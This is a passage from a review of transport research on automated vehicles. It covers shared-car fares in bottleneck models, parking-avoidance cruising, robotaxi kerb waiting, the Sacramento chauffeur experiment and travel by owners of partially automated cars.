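Commuters may pay for an automated car by the trip instead of buying one. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) models commuters who either drive their own car or pay a fare and wait for a shared automated one. The company running the shared cars has fixed costs, such as vehicles and software, so its cost per ride falls as more people use the service.

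Their formulas can be applied to the running example. Suppose the shared cars cut the cost of queueing by 30 per cent and need half the road space of ordinary cars. A shared ride costs 40 cents more than driving, not counting the queue and the company's fixed costs. These fixed costs come to 25 cents for each commuter in the city, including those who drive. The last column shows what a driver loses by queueing and by arriving early or late.

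| How the fare is set | Share of commuters who ride | Cost to a driver |
|---|---|---|
| At the cost of one more ride, with a public subsidy | 79% | $3.77 |
| To break even, once the service is popular | 53% | $4.55 |
| To maximise the company's profit | 39% | $4.99 |
| To break even, with too few riders at the start | 0% | $6.21 |

The break-even rule has two possible outcomes because of the fixed costs. If fewer than a quarter of commuters ride, the break-even fare drives some away, which raises the fare further until the service collapses. If more than a quarter ride, the fare falls and ridership grows to 53 per cent. Satsukawa and Takayama therefore suggest letting the company set its own fares at first, which brings ridership to 39 per cent, and then requiring break-even fares.

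Building more road can raise drivers' costs under the break-even rule. Suppose the city widens the bottleneck by 10 per cent when 53 per cent of commuters ride. Shorter queues make driving more attractive, so some riders switch to their own cars. The fare then rises and more riders leave, until in this example the service has none. Ordinary cars take up twice as much road, so a driver's cost rises from $4.55 to $5.64. Transport economists call this the Downs–Thomson paradox, and first described it for cities where new roads drew passengers away from public transport.

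Low fares can be best for commuters without being best for society. Satsukawa and Takayama define social cost as commuters' costs minus the company's profit. If the cars reduce the road space needed by at least as large a percentage as they reduce the value of travel time, the fares rank the same way for society as for commuters: charging the cost of one more ride is best, then breaking even with a popular service, then the monopoly fare. Otherwise, low fares can attract too many riders, who lengthen each other's queues, and a higher fare can be better for society. If the cars save no road space, the best fare for society is the one an unregulated monopoly would choose. This matches Kataoka's result for the tax, because in both cases commuters' costs stay the same and social cost can only be reduced by collecting more money.

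Cutting headways from 1.8 to 1.2 seconds saves 33 per cent of the road space, which is enough to pass this test if the value of travel time falls by 30 per cent, but not if it falls by 35 per cent. The model assumes that the wait for a pick-up is constant, and accounts for empty trips only by reducing capacity.

### How far the value of travel time falls

The queue depends most on how much the value of travel time falls. The table shows this effect in the running example when everyone has an automated car.

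| Fall in the value of travel time | Longest wait with the same capacity (minutes) | Extra capacity needed to keep the wait at 58 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 11% |
| 20% | 73 | 25% |
| 30% | 83 | 43% |

The reductions in these models are assumed rather than measured. Van den Berg and Verhoef chose 20 per cent because it fell in the middle of the range their model allows, and they considered the true figure even more uncertain than the effect of automation on capacity. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was "little to no guidance" in the literature on realistic values for the benefits of home and work activities in the car.

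For her illustrations, Pudāne assumed that an activity in the car provides 30 per cent of its usual value. She acknowledged that this might seem low, since several studies have found that people work about as productively while travelling as elsewhere. But those studies measured productivity only during the time people spent working, which ranged from none to half of the trip, depending on how they travelled. If the rest of the time is worth little, an average of 30 per cent is plausible.

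Some survey evidence suggests that automated cars would lower the value of travel time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Steck and colleagues as showing that the reduction can be substantial. However, such surveys ask people to imagine a daily routine that most of them have never had. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Driving* that the answers may be speculative and may differ from what people eventually do.

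In their own study, the researchers tried to make the question less abstract by having nine people keep a diary of their journeys for a week. The participants then wrote scenes set in a self-driving car and acted them out in a mock-up cabin with mixed reality, which combines real and computer-generated surroundings. The researchers concluded that what people do in the car depends heavily on what they do before and after the trip. This supports Pudāne's decision to model home and work activities separately, but nine people are far too few to estimate the size of the fall.

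The activities people would choose are also uncertain. In surveys, people more often expect to relax in a self-driving car than to work in one. But Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which commuters typically worked on the way to their jobs and relaxed on the way home. If commuters did the same in self-driving cars, morning queues would grow less than expected from a general fall in the value of travel time, because work is the in-car activity that lengthens queues least.

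Motion sickness could reduce the benefit of either activity. Many people feel ill when they read in a moving car, and frequent braking makes it worse, so time in the car may be hardest to use in stop-and-go traffic. If automation made open-road driving more pleasant but barely improved time in a queue, the queue would hardly grow, and commuters would keep the benefit from the open road.

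## Cars that keep driving instead of paying to park

The bottleneck model does not cover what happens to a car after its owner reaches work. In practice, the price of parking in a city centre discourages many people from driving there. An automated car could avoid that price by dropping off its owner and leaving. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, worked out where such cars would go in downtown San Francisco and how much traffic they would add.

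### What each option costs

An empty car can park in a paid space nearby, drive to a free one further away, go home, or cruise, which means circling until its owner calls it. Drivers who pay to park in downtown San Francisco spend an average of $2.94 an hour. An electric car costs about 13 cents a kilometre to run in the city, including wear and maintenance. From the Ferry Building, the typical free space is 5.6 kilometres away, so a round trip costs $1.46 however long the owner stays. Parking there has a two-hour limit, but the car can then move to another space. Home is 18.3 kilometres away on average, and a round trip costs $4.76 plus any bridge toll.

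The cost of cruising depends on speed. Using tests of four Nissan Leafs, Millard-Ball estimated the cost per hour in dollars as

0.23 + 0.12s

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour. The first term is the cost of running the car's electrical systems. A slow car uses more energy per kilometre, but it covers so few kilometres that an hour of driving costs less. At 14 kilometres an hour, the average on main downtown streets in the afternoon peak of 2017, cruising costs $1.98 an hour. At 2 kilometres an hour it costs 48 cents.

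| Option | 1-hour stay | 4-hour stay | 8-hour stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the average price | $2.94 | $11.76 | $23.52 |
| Free space 5.6 km away | $1.46 | $1.46 | $1.46 |
| Home, 18.3 km away | $4.76 | $4.76 | $4.76 |
| Cruise at 14 km/h | $1.98 | $7.92 | $15.84 |
| Cruise at 2 km/h | $0.48 | $1.92 | $3.84 |

Cruising is cheaper than the free space for stays of less than about 44 minutes at the faster speed, and for stays of up to three hours at the slower speed. The Leafs had no self-driving equipment, and at Millard-Ball's electricity price each kilowatt that sensors and computers draw would add 12.5 cents an hour.

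People rarely drive around to avoid paying for parking today because someone has to stay in the car. But they do it at airports, where mobile phones let drivers circle the terminal until a passenger calls, and many airports now provide free waiting areas to stop this.

### How cruising cars slow each other down

A car that joins a busy street normally harms the others there by slowing them down. But if those cars are empty and driving only to avoid paying for parking, going slower saves their owners money. Owners therefore have a reason to send their cruising cars to the same streets, which delays the people travelling there.

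Millard-Ball tested whether cars could do this without communicating. He released 7,500 cruising cars into a computer model of the downtown street network, one every two seconds. At each junction a car turned into the slowest street, or the one with the most cars if there was a tie. It avoided streets that were completely jammed so it could still get back to its owner. Once 4,000 cars were cruising, equivalent to less than 15 per cent of the cars parked downtown at the busiest time, their speed had fallen below 2 kilometres an hour. Cars that turned at random were about 5 kilometres an hour faster.

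The jams covered only a small part of the network. The model included no other traffic, so real speeds would probably be lower, and it can't be used to estimate how much the cruising cars would delay anyone else.

Millard-Ball assigned each of 86,453 daily car trips to its cheapest option, assuming that every car was automated and electric and that cruising cars moved at 2 kilometres an hour.

| Cheapest option | Share of trips | Average cost per trip | Extra distance per trip |
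|---|---|---|---|
| Park as before (already free) | 39% | $0.00 | 0 km |
| Free street space | 13% | $1.34 | 10.3 km |
| Return home | 8% | $0.65 | 5.0 km |
| Cruise | 40% | $0.64 | 2.7 km |

The assumed speed is roughly consistent with these choices. Cruising cars would wait an average of 80 minutes, which over a 12-hour day puts about 3,800 of them on the streets at once. If they moved at 14 kilometres an hour instead, only 6 per cent of trips would involve cruising, and far fewer cars would be there to create a jam.

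Bahrami, Vignon and colleagues (2021), in *Parking Management of Automated Vehicles in Downtown Areas*, apply Wardrop's user equilibrium to the choice of parking and show that a city can have several equilibria of this kind. Suppose 3,000 cars can either park outside the centre for $1.50 an hour or cruise at Millard-Ball's costs, and every 250 cruising cars slow traffic by 1 kilometre an hour, starting from 14. If no one cruises, cruising would cost about $2 an hour, so everyone parking is an equilibrium. If all 3,000 cruise, traffic moves at 2 kilometres an hour and cruising costs 48 cents an hour, so that is an equilibrium too. The tipping point is about 930 cruising cars, above which cruising is cheaper than parking.

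Cheaper parking would clear this jam only if the price fell below 48 cents an hour. A toll of $1.10 for each hour on downtown streets would also clear it, because cruising would then cost at least $1.58 an hour. Bahrami and colleagues likewise find that a toll based on time can prevent the congested outcome, while changing the price or supply of parking may not work without one. *Curbing cruising-as-substitution-for-parking in automated mobility* (Radvand, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to tolls and parking supply that vary through the day.

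### Would traffic double?

Averaged over all trips, including those that already park free, the cost of parking falls by 90 per cent, from $4.66 to $0.48. Millard-Ball estimated the effect on the number of trips with a price elasticity of −0.3, a typical value from earlier research. It implies

new trips / old trips = (0.48/4.66)^−0.3 = 1.98

or 98 per cent more trips. Driving to free spaces, going home and cruising add an average of 2.8 kilometres to a round trip of 36.3, or another 8 per cent. Adding the two gives his headline figure, a 106 per cent increase in vehicle travel to, from and within downtown. If the new trips also involved extra empty driving, the increase would be 113 per cent.

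Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from people who start driving because parking has become cheap. The cost of cruising has little effect. With the same elasticity, travel rises by 102 per cent if cars cruise at half a kilometre an hour and by 112 per cent if they cruise at 14. The rise is larger at the higher speed because more cars drive to distant free spaces. The increase depends much more on the elasticity, and is 65 per cent at −0.20 and 145 per cent at −0.38, the range from studies of downtown San Francisco.

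The formula is hard to trust for such a large price cut. The same formula predicts that a further fall from 48 cents to 5 cents would almost double the number of trips again, but few people would change their plans to save 43 cents. The calculation also applies the price cut to everyone, although parking is already free for 39 per cent of trips. If the cut affects only trips with paid parking, the overall number of trips rises by 59 per cent. Millard-Ball cites a study of Portland, Oregon, in which a $6 daily parking charge cut the share of commuters driving alone from 62 per cent to 46 per cent. Removing such a charge would raise solo driving by about a third.

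He also gives a reason to expect a stronger response. When San Francisco cut its parking tax from 25 to 10 per cent, commuter driving rose almost in proportion, perhaps because so many people downtown could choose between a car and public transport.

The calculation doesn't account for congestion, which would limit the growth in traffic. In the earlier single-road example, if twice as many people wanted to drive at any given travel time, traffic would rise by only 50 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,500 cars an hour, and the trip would take 25 minutes instead of 20. Millard-Ball offers his figures as an illustration of the size of the effect, not a prediction.

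Earlier work that left out these responses found much less extra driving. In a simulation of Seattle by Harper and colleagues, which Millard-Ball reviews, automated cars chose between downtown and remote parking. Their owners saved about $18 a day, and vehicle travel rose by 2.5 per cent. The simulation did not let cars cruise or go home, and it assumed that cheaper parking would not lead anyone to make extra trips.

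### Owners and cities that respond

Owners care about more than running costs. At 2 kilometres an hour, a car one kilometre away needs half an hour to return, and many people would pay a few dollars to avoid that wait or the risk of a scrape. Carmakers, who decide what the software allows, might also refuse to offer a setting that makes cars seek out traffic jams, particularly if they could be blamed for the congestion. Sending a car home or to a free street space needs no such setting, so owners are more likely to use these ways of avoiding parking fees.

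Cities could put meters on the free spaces. Cruising is harder to ban, because a car driving around to avoid parking looks the same as one on an errand. Cheap parking at the edge of the centre would draw some cars off the street, but it would also make driving downtown cheaper and attract more trips. The same would happen if private garages cut their prices to compete, a response that Millard-Ball leaves out.

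Millard-Ball argues for charging cars for the time they spend on the street, whether parked or moving, plus a second charge for distance or energy. Where parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs 48 cents an hour, a charge of $3.52 an hour would remove the incentive to cruise. But if the charge applied only downtown, many cars could avoid it by going home. For an eight-hour stay, the average trip home and back costs $4.76, far less than paid parking, and doubles the driving in the commute. He also suggests a surcharge on empty cars, which could cover these trips.

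Washington, DC, is considering charging commercial fleets by distance alone. The councillor behind the bill wants the charge to discourage companies from sending empty robotaxis around the city, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the rate is 15 cents a mile and that the council planned to spend the summer refining the bill. The charge would add $1.30 to an hour of cruising at 14 kilometres an hour, but only 19 cents at 2 kilometres an hour. It would therefore deter long empty drives but strengthen the incentive to pass time in slow traffic. Business and community groups proposed a fee per trip instead, which would not charge for empty driving.

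### Robotaxis waiting for the next passenger

Robotaxi passengers have no car to park, so the price of parking would no longer discourage them from going downtown, though the fare might. The cars would still need somewhere to wait between passengers, especially outside rush hour.

Researchers at UC Irvine, UC Berkeley and Ajou University in South Korea simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco, with and without permission to wait at the kerb. Hubbard (2026) reports in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* that the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day without kerb waiting. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, told Hubbard that banning kerb waiting increased total distance by 60 per cent. With kerb waiting, the fleet would therefore drive roughly 355,000 kilometres a day, about 37 per cent less. Hubbard's introduction mistakenly gives the reduction from allowing kerb waiting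 as nearly 60 per cent, which is the increase caused by banning it.

Fleisher (2026), who manages policy research at Waymo, writes in *Waymo Speaks* that the study also found kerb waiting cut empty distance by more than 60 per cent. The figures are compatible if passengers travel the same distance in both cases. Empty driving would then make up about 60 per cent of the fleet's distance with a ban and just under 40 per cent without one.

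The size of the effect depends on what idle cars do when they cannot stop. In the simulation, the software sends them on short made-up trips around places where it predicts demand. The ban adds about 125 kilometres a day for each car, which would take nearly nine hours at 14 kilometres an hour. Millard-Ball's cruising cars would cover only 18 kilometres in that time but would obstruct the street for as long. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of the congestion idle cars cause, and Hyland and his colleagues did not model congestion.

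A complete ban is also an extreme case. Autofleet, whose software ran the simulation, reports that banning waiting only in residential areas and at metered spaces increased empty travel by 5.4 per cent. San Francisco has no general ban, which is why Chris Kucera, a transport campaigner, called the comparison strange in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026). Waymo's cars do stop at kerbs there, sometimes illegally. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) gives the total since January 2025.

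Waymo has an interest in the result. It approached the researchers and helped design the experiments, and Kucera writes that it paid for the study. Hyland said his team made the final choices and did not rerun anything at Waymo's request. Autofleet says Waymo supplied data, but Hyland denies this and says the trip and parking data came from two other companies. There is little doubt that a ban increases driving, as Hyland said, but there is a dispute over who should pay for kerb space.

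Kucera wants cities to charge for parking, and argues that a modest fee would probably still cost an operator less than driving empty. By Millard-Ball's estimates, which use the running costs of a Nissan Leaf, an operator would pay up to $1.98 an hour to park rather than circle at 14 kilometres an hour, but only up to 48 cents if its cars could crawl. A robotaxi probably costs more to run than a Leaf, which would raise both limits.

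### A projection for New York

Kerb space is scarcer in New York, where robotaxis do not yet carry passengers. In July 2026 the campaign group Open Plans and a research programme at Hunter College projected what would happen if they did. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compares Waymo's cars in California, which drive 1.71 miles in total for every mile with a passenger, with New York's Uber and Lyft cars, which drive 1.49. Replacing the Uber and Lyft cars with robotaxis that matched Waymo's California ratio would mean 14.8 per cent more driving for the same trips.

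The projection then adjusts for parking. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58 per cent of their waiting time parked. Open Plans assumes that each percentage-point drop in that share adds 1.5 per cent to empty miles, so a fall from 58 to 33 per cent increases empty miles by about 37 per cent.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* reports that a fleet of 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if they came on top of existing taxi traffic, and about 62,000 more if they could park for only a quarter of their waiting time. If they carried only passengers who would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft, the same ratios imply about 38,000 extra miles before the parking adjustment. Total mileage therefore depends more on whether robotaxis replace other cars or add to them than on whether they can park while waiting.

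Waymo objects mainly that the projection treats California's density as comparable to New York's. Fleisher points out that cars in a dense city drive a shorter distance to their next passenger. She also says about 40 per cent of ride-hailing miles in general are empty, close to the 42 per cent implied by the 1.71 figure. If she is right, differences between the cities, rather than automation, may explain much of the gap. A fair test would compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same city.

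Density does not reduce the empty miles driven by a car that has no passenger to collect and nowhere to stop. Waymo agrees with its critics that parking matters, and the simulation it requested implies a larger effect than Open Plans assumes. Under the Open Plans rule, having no parking at all would increase empty miles by 87 per cent from their level in California. In the San Francisco simulation, the ban increases them by more than 150 per cent, though cars there could wait at the kerb more freely before the ban.

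Fleisher argues that New York could make room because its kerb space is limited by policy, not by a physical shortage. She adds that Waymo has good reason to avoid empty miles because it pays for them, whereas Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers. A Waymo spokesman told Streetsblog USA that the share of its California miles driven empty was falling, but Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half are now empty. Paying for those miles gives Waymo a reason to reduce its own costs, but not the delay its empty cars cause other people.

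## Households given a chauffeur in place of a self-driving car

Privately owned automated cars have hardly been on sale, so nobody has records of how far they drive empty, as robotaxi companies do for their fleets. To imitate owning one, Mustapha Harb, Joan Walker, Giovanni Circella and other transport researchers, mostly at the University of California, paid professional drivers to drive one of a household's own cars. As with an automated car, people could work or rest on the way, lend the car to a friend, or send it out with only the chauffeur aboard to collect groceries or go home and wait.

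The researchers tracked each household's travel for an ordinary week, then while it had the chauffeur, then for another ordinary week. The chauffeur was free, but households still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. An extra trip therefore cost as much as before, but nobody in the household had to drive, and the chauffeur could run errands alone.

### The Bay Area pilot

*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a first trial around San Francisco in the summer of 2017. Four young adults, four people from families and five retirees each had 60 hours of chauffeur service to use within a week.

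The households' combined driving rose by 83 per cent, from 3,344 miles in an average week without a chauffeur to 6,118 with one. Car trips after 6 pm rose by 88 per cent and trips of more than 20 miles by 91 per cent. All 13 participants sent the car off without them at some point, for example to pick up laundry, a meal or a friend. The chauffeur was alone in the car for 582 of the 2,774 extra miles, or 21 per cent.

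Retirees increased their evening and long-distance travel most. According to Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*, every one of them went wine tasting in Napa, a trip they had long wanted to make but were not comfortable driving. In one family, most of the extra miles came from children riding without a parent.

The pilot followed one person and one car per household, so some of the extra miles could have replaced driving in another family car. Participants said in interviews that this was rare for trips the car made without them. They hardly used public transport in their ordinary weeks, so the pilot could not show whether people would give it up.

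### The Sacramento study

The larger study, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022), addressed both problems. The researchers recruited car-owning households from a 2018 travel survey of the Sacramento region and deliberately included many that also walked, cycled or took public transport. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 34 households had a chauffeur for one week and nine had one for two weeks, again for 60 hours a week. The researchers tracked every car in each household, and the chauffeurs recorded who was aboard.

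The table shows the change from ordinary weeks. The last column leaves out trips the chauffeur drove alone, which would be empty trips in an automated car.

| | All trips | Without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +60% | +33% |
| Miles travelled by any means | +44% | +21% |
| Trips by any means | +25% | +3% |
| Car trips | +39% | +12% |
| Trips of more than 20 miles | +75% | +50% |
| Trips after 6 pm | +20% | +5% |

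People made about as many trips as before, but they went further. The number of social and recreational trips rose by only 5 per cent, while their average length rose by 46 per cent. The large rise in evening travel seen in the pilot did not recur. Excluding empty trips, the change in evening travel was small enough to be due to chance.

Harb and colleagues write in their summary that empty trips produced over half of the extra miles. In their detailed breakdown, 47.5 per cent came from trips with only the chauffeur aboard, and another 6.1 per cent from trips whose only passengers were children of the household or friends and relatives from outside it. In *A Beauty or a Beast?*, his dissertation on both experiments, Harb attributes about 50 per cent of the rise to these two kinds of trip together, 40 per cent to longer trips and 10 per cent to people switching to the car from other ways of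 travelling.

Picking people up and returning home made up 78 per cent of the empty miles. These trips took the car to where someone would need it next or where it could park for free. Errands made up 13 per cent of the empty miles and shopping 4 per cent. Together, errands and shopping accounted for about 8 per cent of the total increase in driving.

This also let households use one car for trips that would otherwise have needed two. The chauffeured car drove 114 per cent further than in ordinary weeks, while the households' other cars drove 53 per cent less. One participant expected her family to need only one driverless car, because the chauffeur could take her and her husband separately. That would mean fewer parked cars in a city, but more driving between dropping off one passenger and picking up the next.

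Public transport trips fell by 71 per cent, ride-hailing trips by 58 per cent, cycling by 37 per cent and walking by 13 per cent. The fall in walking may be due to chance, and the public transport figure comes from nine households, which had used it mainly for commuting and for long journeys such as to San Francisco. Commuters who switched to the car often had the chauffeur take it home from downtown Sacramento, where parking is scarce and expensive. Jarrett Walker had warned in 2015 that commuters would send their cars home. A bus passenger who switches to the car and does this adds two round trips to the road each day.

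### Who drove more

| Household | Miles driven | Without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | +121% | +101% |
| One person | +113% | +58% |
| Family with children | +18% | −10% |
| Under 127 miles a week in 2018 | +137% | +110% |
| 127 to 243 miles a week | +93% | +52% |
| Over 243 miles a week | +27% | +5% |
| Suburban | +75% | +48% |
| Rural | +47% | +21% |
| Urban | +34% | +9% |

Retired people were in the car for nearly all of their extra travel. Five older participants had said beforehand that a health condition or anxiety limited their driving at night or on highways. The largest increase, 700 per cent, was in a household of an older person and someone whose disability prevented them from driving. The older person's car travel rose by about 350 per cent. The disabled person had travelled about 200 miles a week by public transport. With the chauffeur, their commute fell from an hour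 to half an hour, and they travelled twice as far for social activities.

Families with children, by contrast, did less of their travel in the car, and all of their increase was empty driving. Harb and colleagues suggest that their schedules left little room for more travel. Empty driving also made up roughly three-quarters of the increase in urban households, which matters for congestion because city streets have the least spare capacity.

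The percentages exaggerate how much light drivers added to total mileage. Households in the highest-mileage group drove about 520 miles in an ordinary week, so a 27 per cent rise meant about 140 more miles. A household that normally drove 100 miles would have added 137 miles with a 137 per cent rise. The groups were also small and overlapped. Low-income households increased their driving by 63 per cent and high-income households by 36 per cent, but there were only 10 low-income households, and most of the 13 high-income households were families.

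### How far to trust the 60 per cent

Some features of the experiment probably limited how much households travelled. The chauffeur was available for 60 of the 168 hours in a week, and households had to book most of those hours in advance, which ruled out many spontaneous trips. About half of participants also said that having a stranger in the car made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and one cancelled a late outing because she wanted the same chauffeur early the next morning. Seventy per cent thought they would have used a real automated car more, but they were guessing, and two-thirds of them had also said they could not wait for such cars.

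The study left out households without a car, some of which include people who cannot drive and might gain the most from automation. It was also too short for anyone to move further from work, which could add much more driving than a few errands.

The novelty of having a chauffeur could have either lowered or raised the amount of driving. Two-thirds of participants said the chauffeur period was too short to settle into a routine, but some admitted looking for ways to use a service they would soon lose. One chauffeur made a 120-mile round trip to deliver a package. Excluding trips that started or ended outside the region reduces the rise in driving from 60 to 44 per cent. Of the nine households with a chauffeur for two weeks, six drove less in the second week than in the first, although single long outings explain much of the difference.

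People may also have saved up trips for the chauffeur, and a third said they had. Harb and colleagues found no significant difference between the weeks before and after, but they would also have found none if households had moved trips from both about equally. Their comparison with the 2018 survey is a better check, because nobody was expecting a chauffeur then. It showed no significant difference either, but with 43 households it could easily miss a difference small enough to seem unimportant but large enough to affect the result. For example, if a household drove 100 miles in each ordinary week and 160 with the chauffeur, its travel would appear to rise by 60 per cent. If it had moved five miles from the week before and five from the week after, the true rise would be from 105 miles to 150, or 43 per cent.

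The participants were also unusual. Of 862 invited households, 50 signed up, and 88 per cent of the adults who took part had a degree, compared with 29 per cent in the region. In an interview before the experiment, the researchers told them which errands an automated car could run, which may have encouraged them to try some. In Harb's dissertation, 95 per cent of the households sent the car out empty. For *How Will Use of Autonomous Vehicles for Running Errands*, Pendyala, Khoeini and Batur (2022) surveyed 3,358 people in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Tampa in 2019, and only about half liked the idea of sending an automated car on errands. But those who did were also more likely to want to own one, so early buyers may behave more like the Sacramento volunteers than like the public.

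Not charging households for the driver matters less than it may seem, because a purchase price or flat monthly fee would limit who has an automated car but would not make each trip more expensive. A per-mile charge would raise the cost of each trip, so the experiment probably overstates travel under that kind of pricing. It probably understates travel if automated cars are electric and cheap to run, since the participants paid to run the cars they already had.

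The study ended just as the pandemic began, before its last seven households got their chauffeur. More people have worked from home since then, so fewer cars would drive home empty after dropping someone at work. The Sacramento figure is therefore probably somewhat too high for today, though people with flexible hours may find more uses for the car during the day.

None of these problems is likely to turn the increase into a decrease, but they make it unsafe to apply the 60 per cent figure to a whole population. Harb and colleagues chose not to weight their results to represent the region.

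### If everyone drove like this

Forty-three households in a region of 2.5 million people are too few to noticeably slow the roads, so they chose their trips at the speeds that everyone else's driving produced. The 60 per cent is therefore a shift in demand at those speeds, not an equilibrium, and even a perfect measurement of it would not be a traffic forecast.

The single-road example shows the difference, if we treat extra miles as extra cars. At the start, 1,000 cars an hour make the trip in 20 minutes. If 60 per cent more drivers wanted to make the trip at any given travel time, 1,600 cars an hour would set out at first. The trip would then take 26 minutes, and some drivers would give up. Traffic would settle at 1,333 cars an hour, a third more than at the start, and the trip would take 23.3 minutes. To carry all 1,600 cars in 20 minutes, the road would need 60 per cent more capacity.

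The household figure is a better guide while few people have self-driving cars. If a tenth of households had them, the trip would take only 24 seconds longer. Those households would drive 57 per cent more than before, and the others would drive 2 per cent less.

Slower roads may deter trips with people aboard more than empty trips, because an empty car has no one aboard to lose time. If all 285 empty trips an hour in this example went ahead however slow the roads became, traffic would settle at about 1,362 cars an hour, with each trip taking about 23.6 minutes. Trips with someone aboard would rise by 8 per cent, instead of the 32 per cent that people would choose at the original speed.

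People who can relax in the car may also put up with more delay. In a follow-up, *Estimating short-term travel demand models that incorporate personally owned autonomous vehicles*, Harb and colleagues fitted demand models to the travel of 71 people from the Sacramento study. They estimated that the value of travel time fell by 60 per cent during the chauffeur weeks. On the single road, that means θ = 0.4. By coincidence, 1,600 people would again want to drive if the trip took 20 minutes, even without empty trips. But fewer would drop out as the road slowed, and traffic would settle at 1,500 cars and a 25-minute trip.

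A fall of 60 per cent is far larger than the 20 or 30 per cent common in theoretical work. In the bottleneck example, commuters would rather queue than reach work early once the fall exceeds 39 per cent. The 60 per cent estimate may be too high, because a chauffeur also spares people the search for parking and the walk from the car, and the estimated fall in the cost of travel time may include some of that convenience.

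The follow-up also suggests that city planners could keep most of their existing models, lower the value of time in a car, and add empty trips as a separate component. This is because there was no significant change in how often people travelled, when they left or how they chose destinations, apart from the effect of a lower value of travel time. Planners would also have to adjust for journeys to other regions, which were 54 per cent more frequent with a chauffeur.

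Simulations that include other drivers' responses often show smaller increases. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), a review of research on future scenarios, cites one in which total driving rises by 3 per cent when a fifth of cars are automated and their users value travel time 25 per cent less. If the owners of those cars did all the extra driving, each would drive about 15 per cent more, a quarter of the Sacramento figure. But in another simulation it cites, where automated cars may park only in outer districts, total driving rises to 2.9 times its original level, and empty cars account for 62 per cent of it.

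Extra miles also cause little delay if they fall outside the rush hour. A retired couple's trip to a winery on a weekday morning may hardly affect anyone, but a car that goes home after the morning commute has to return in time for the evening one. The published Sacramento results separate evening trips from the rest of the day but do not show how much driving households added at the busiest times and places, which is needed to forecast congestion.

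Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new households. A chauffeur for one week cost the researchers about $2,500 per household in Sacramento, so a sample of a thousand households would cost $2.5 million. Sales of driverless cars may soon provide cheaper evidence. In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to buy its two-seat Cybercab for personal use (Reuters, *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab for personal use*, 2026). Levin reports a price of $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. As in the experiment, an extra trip would not add to these charges. But the car will drive only within certain zones, and in early December Tesla had not finished the software that private owners need.

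## Owners of cars with partial automation

Millions of people already own cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite estimates that between 46 and 85 per cent of new cars sold in the United States in 2022 had such systems, depending on the definition. These cars can't run errands alone, and their drivers are not supposed to work or sleep, so if owners drive more, it is probably because driving has become less tiring and stressful.

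### More long trips

For *Travel Behavior Changes Among Users of Partially Automated Vehicles* (2020), Scott Hardman, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, interviewed 36 owners of Teslas with Autopilot, the company's partial automation system. He did not mention Autopilot until well into each interview, to see whether owners would bring it up themselves. Seventeen owners thought they travelled at least a little more than in their previous car, 16 saw no change and three could not judge.

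Thirteen of the 17 gave Autopilot as a reason, but none said it was the only one. Their cars were also quieter and cheaper to run than their old ones, and some owners could charge for free. When Hardman asked the 13 to imagine losing Autopilot, 10 said they would travel less. Nine interviewees had replaced some flights with drives. One used to fly to Oregon every month to see family and had not flown for a year.

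A larger survey followed in November 2019, with answers from 940 Californians who used partial automation in electric or plug-in hybrid cars and from 340 who used only adaptive cruise control (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021, *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*).

| | Autopilot (628 users) | Other partial automation (312) | Adaptive cruise control only (340) |
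|---|---|---|---|
| More long-distance travel because of the system | 36% | 21% | 15% |
| More local travel because of the system | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Without it, would change route to avoid congestion | 40% | 30% | 27% |
| Without it, would change travel time to avoid congestion | 38% | 26% | 22% |

Users of systems that do more of the driving were more likely to report extra travel, as one would expect if automation causes it. But Autopilot users may differ from the others in ways that affect how much they travel. They were wealthy, with an average household income of $210,000.

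Long weekend drives add less to congestion than commuting does, and few owners reported more local travel. Among Autopilot users, those with a stressful commute were less likely than others to report additional long trips. Hardman and colleagues suggest that these people are tired of driving by the weekend.

### Minding congestion less

The lower half of the table may matter more for traffic. Hardman and colleagues asked what people would do without the system, to keep everything else about the car the same, including its low running costs. They infer that people who would start avoiding congestion without the system drive in it now because of automation. Ten of the 36 interviewees had said something similar, and one no longer felt "homicidal" in stop-and-go traffic.

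The inference is reasonable, but it depends on a hypothetical question, and people may misjudge how they would react to losing the system. Most Autopilot users also did not expect to change their route or travel time.

Congestion normally limits its own growth, because people change their plans as delays get longer. If drivers with partial automation do mind delay less, they would put up with more of it before changing their plans, and congestion would settle at a higher level.

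In the single-road example, each extra minute of delay deters 50 drivers an hour. Suppose everyone has a system that makes the minutes lost to congestion 30 per cent less unpleasant but does not affect the rest of the trip. Each extra minute then deters 35 drivers an hour. Traffic settles at 1,111 cars an hour instead of 1,000, and the trip takes 21.1 minutes instead of 20.

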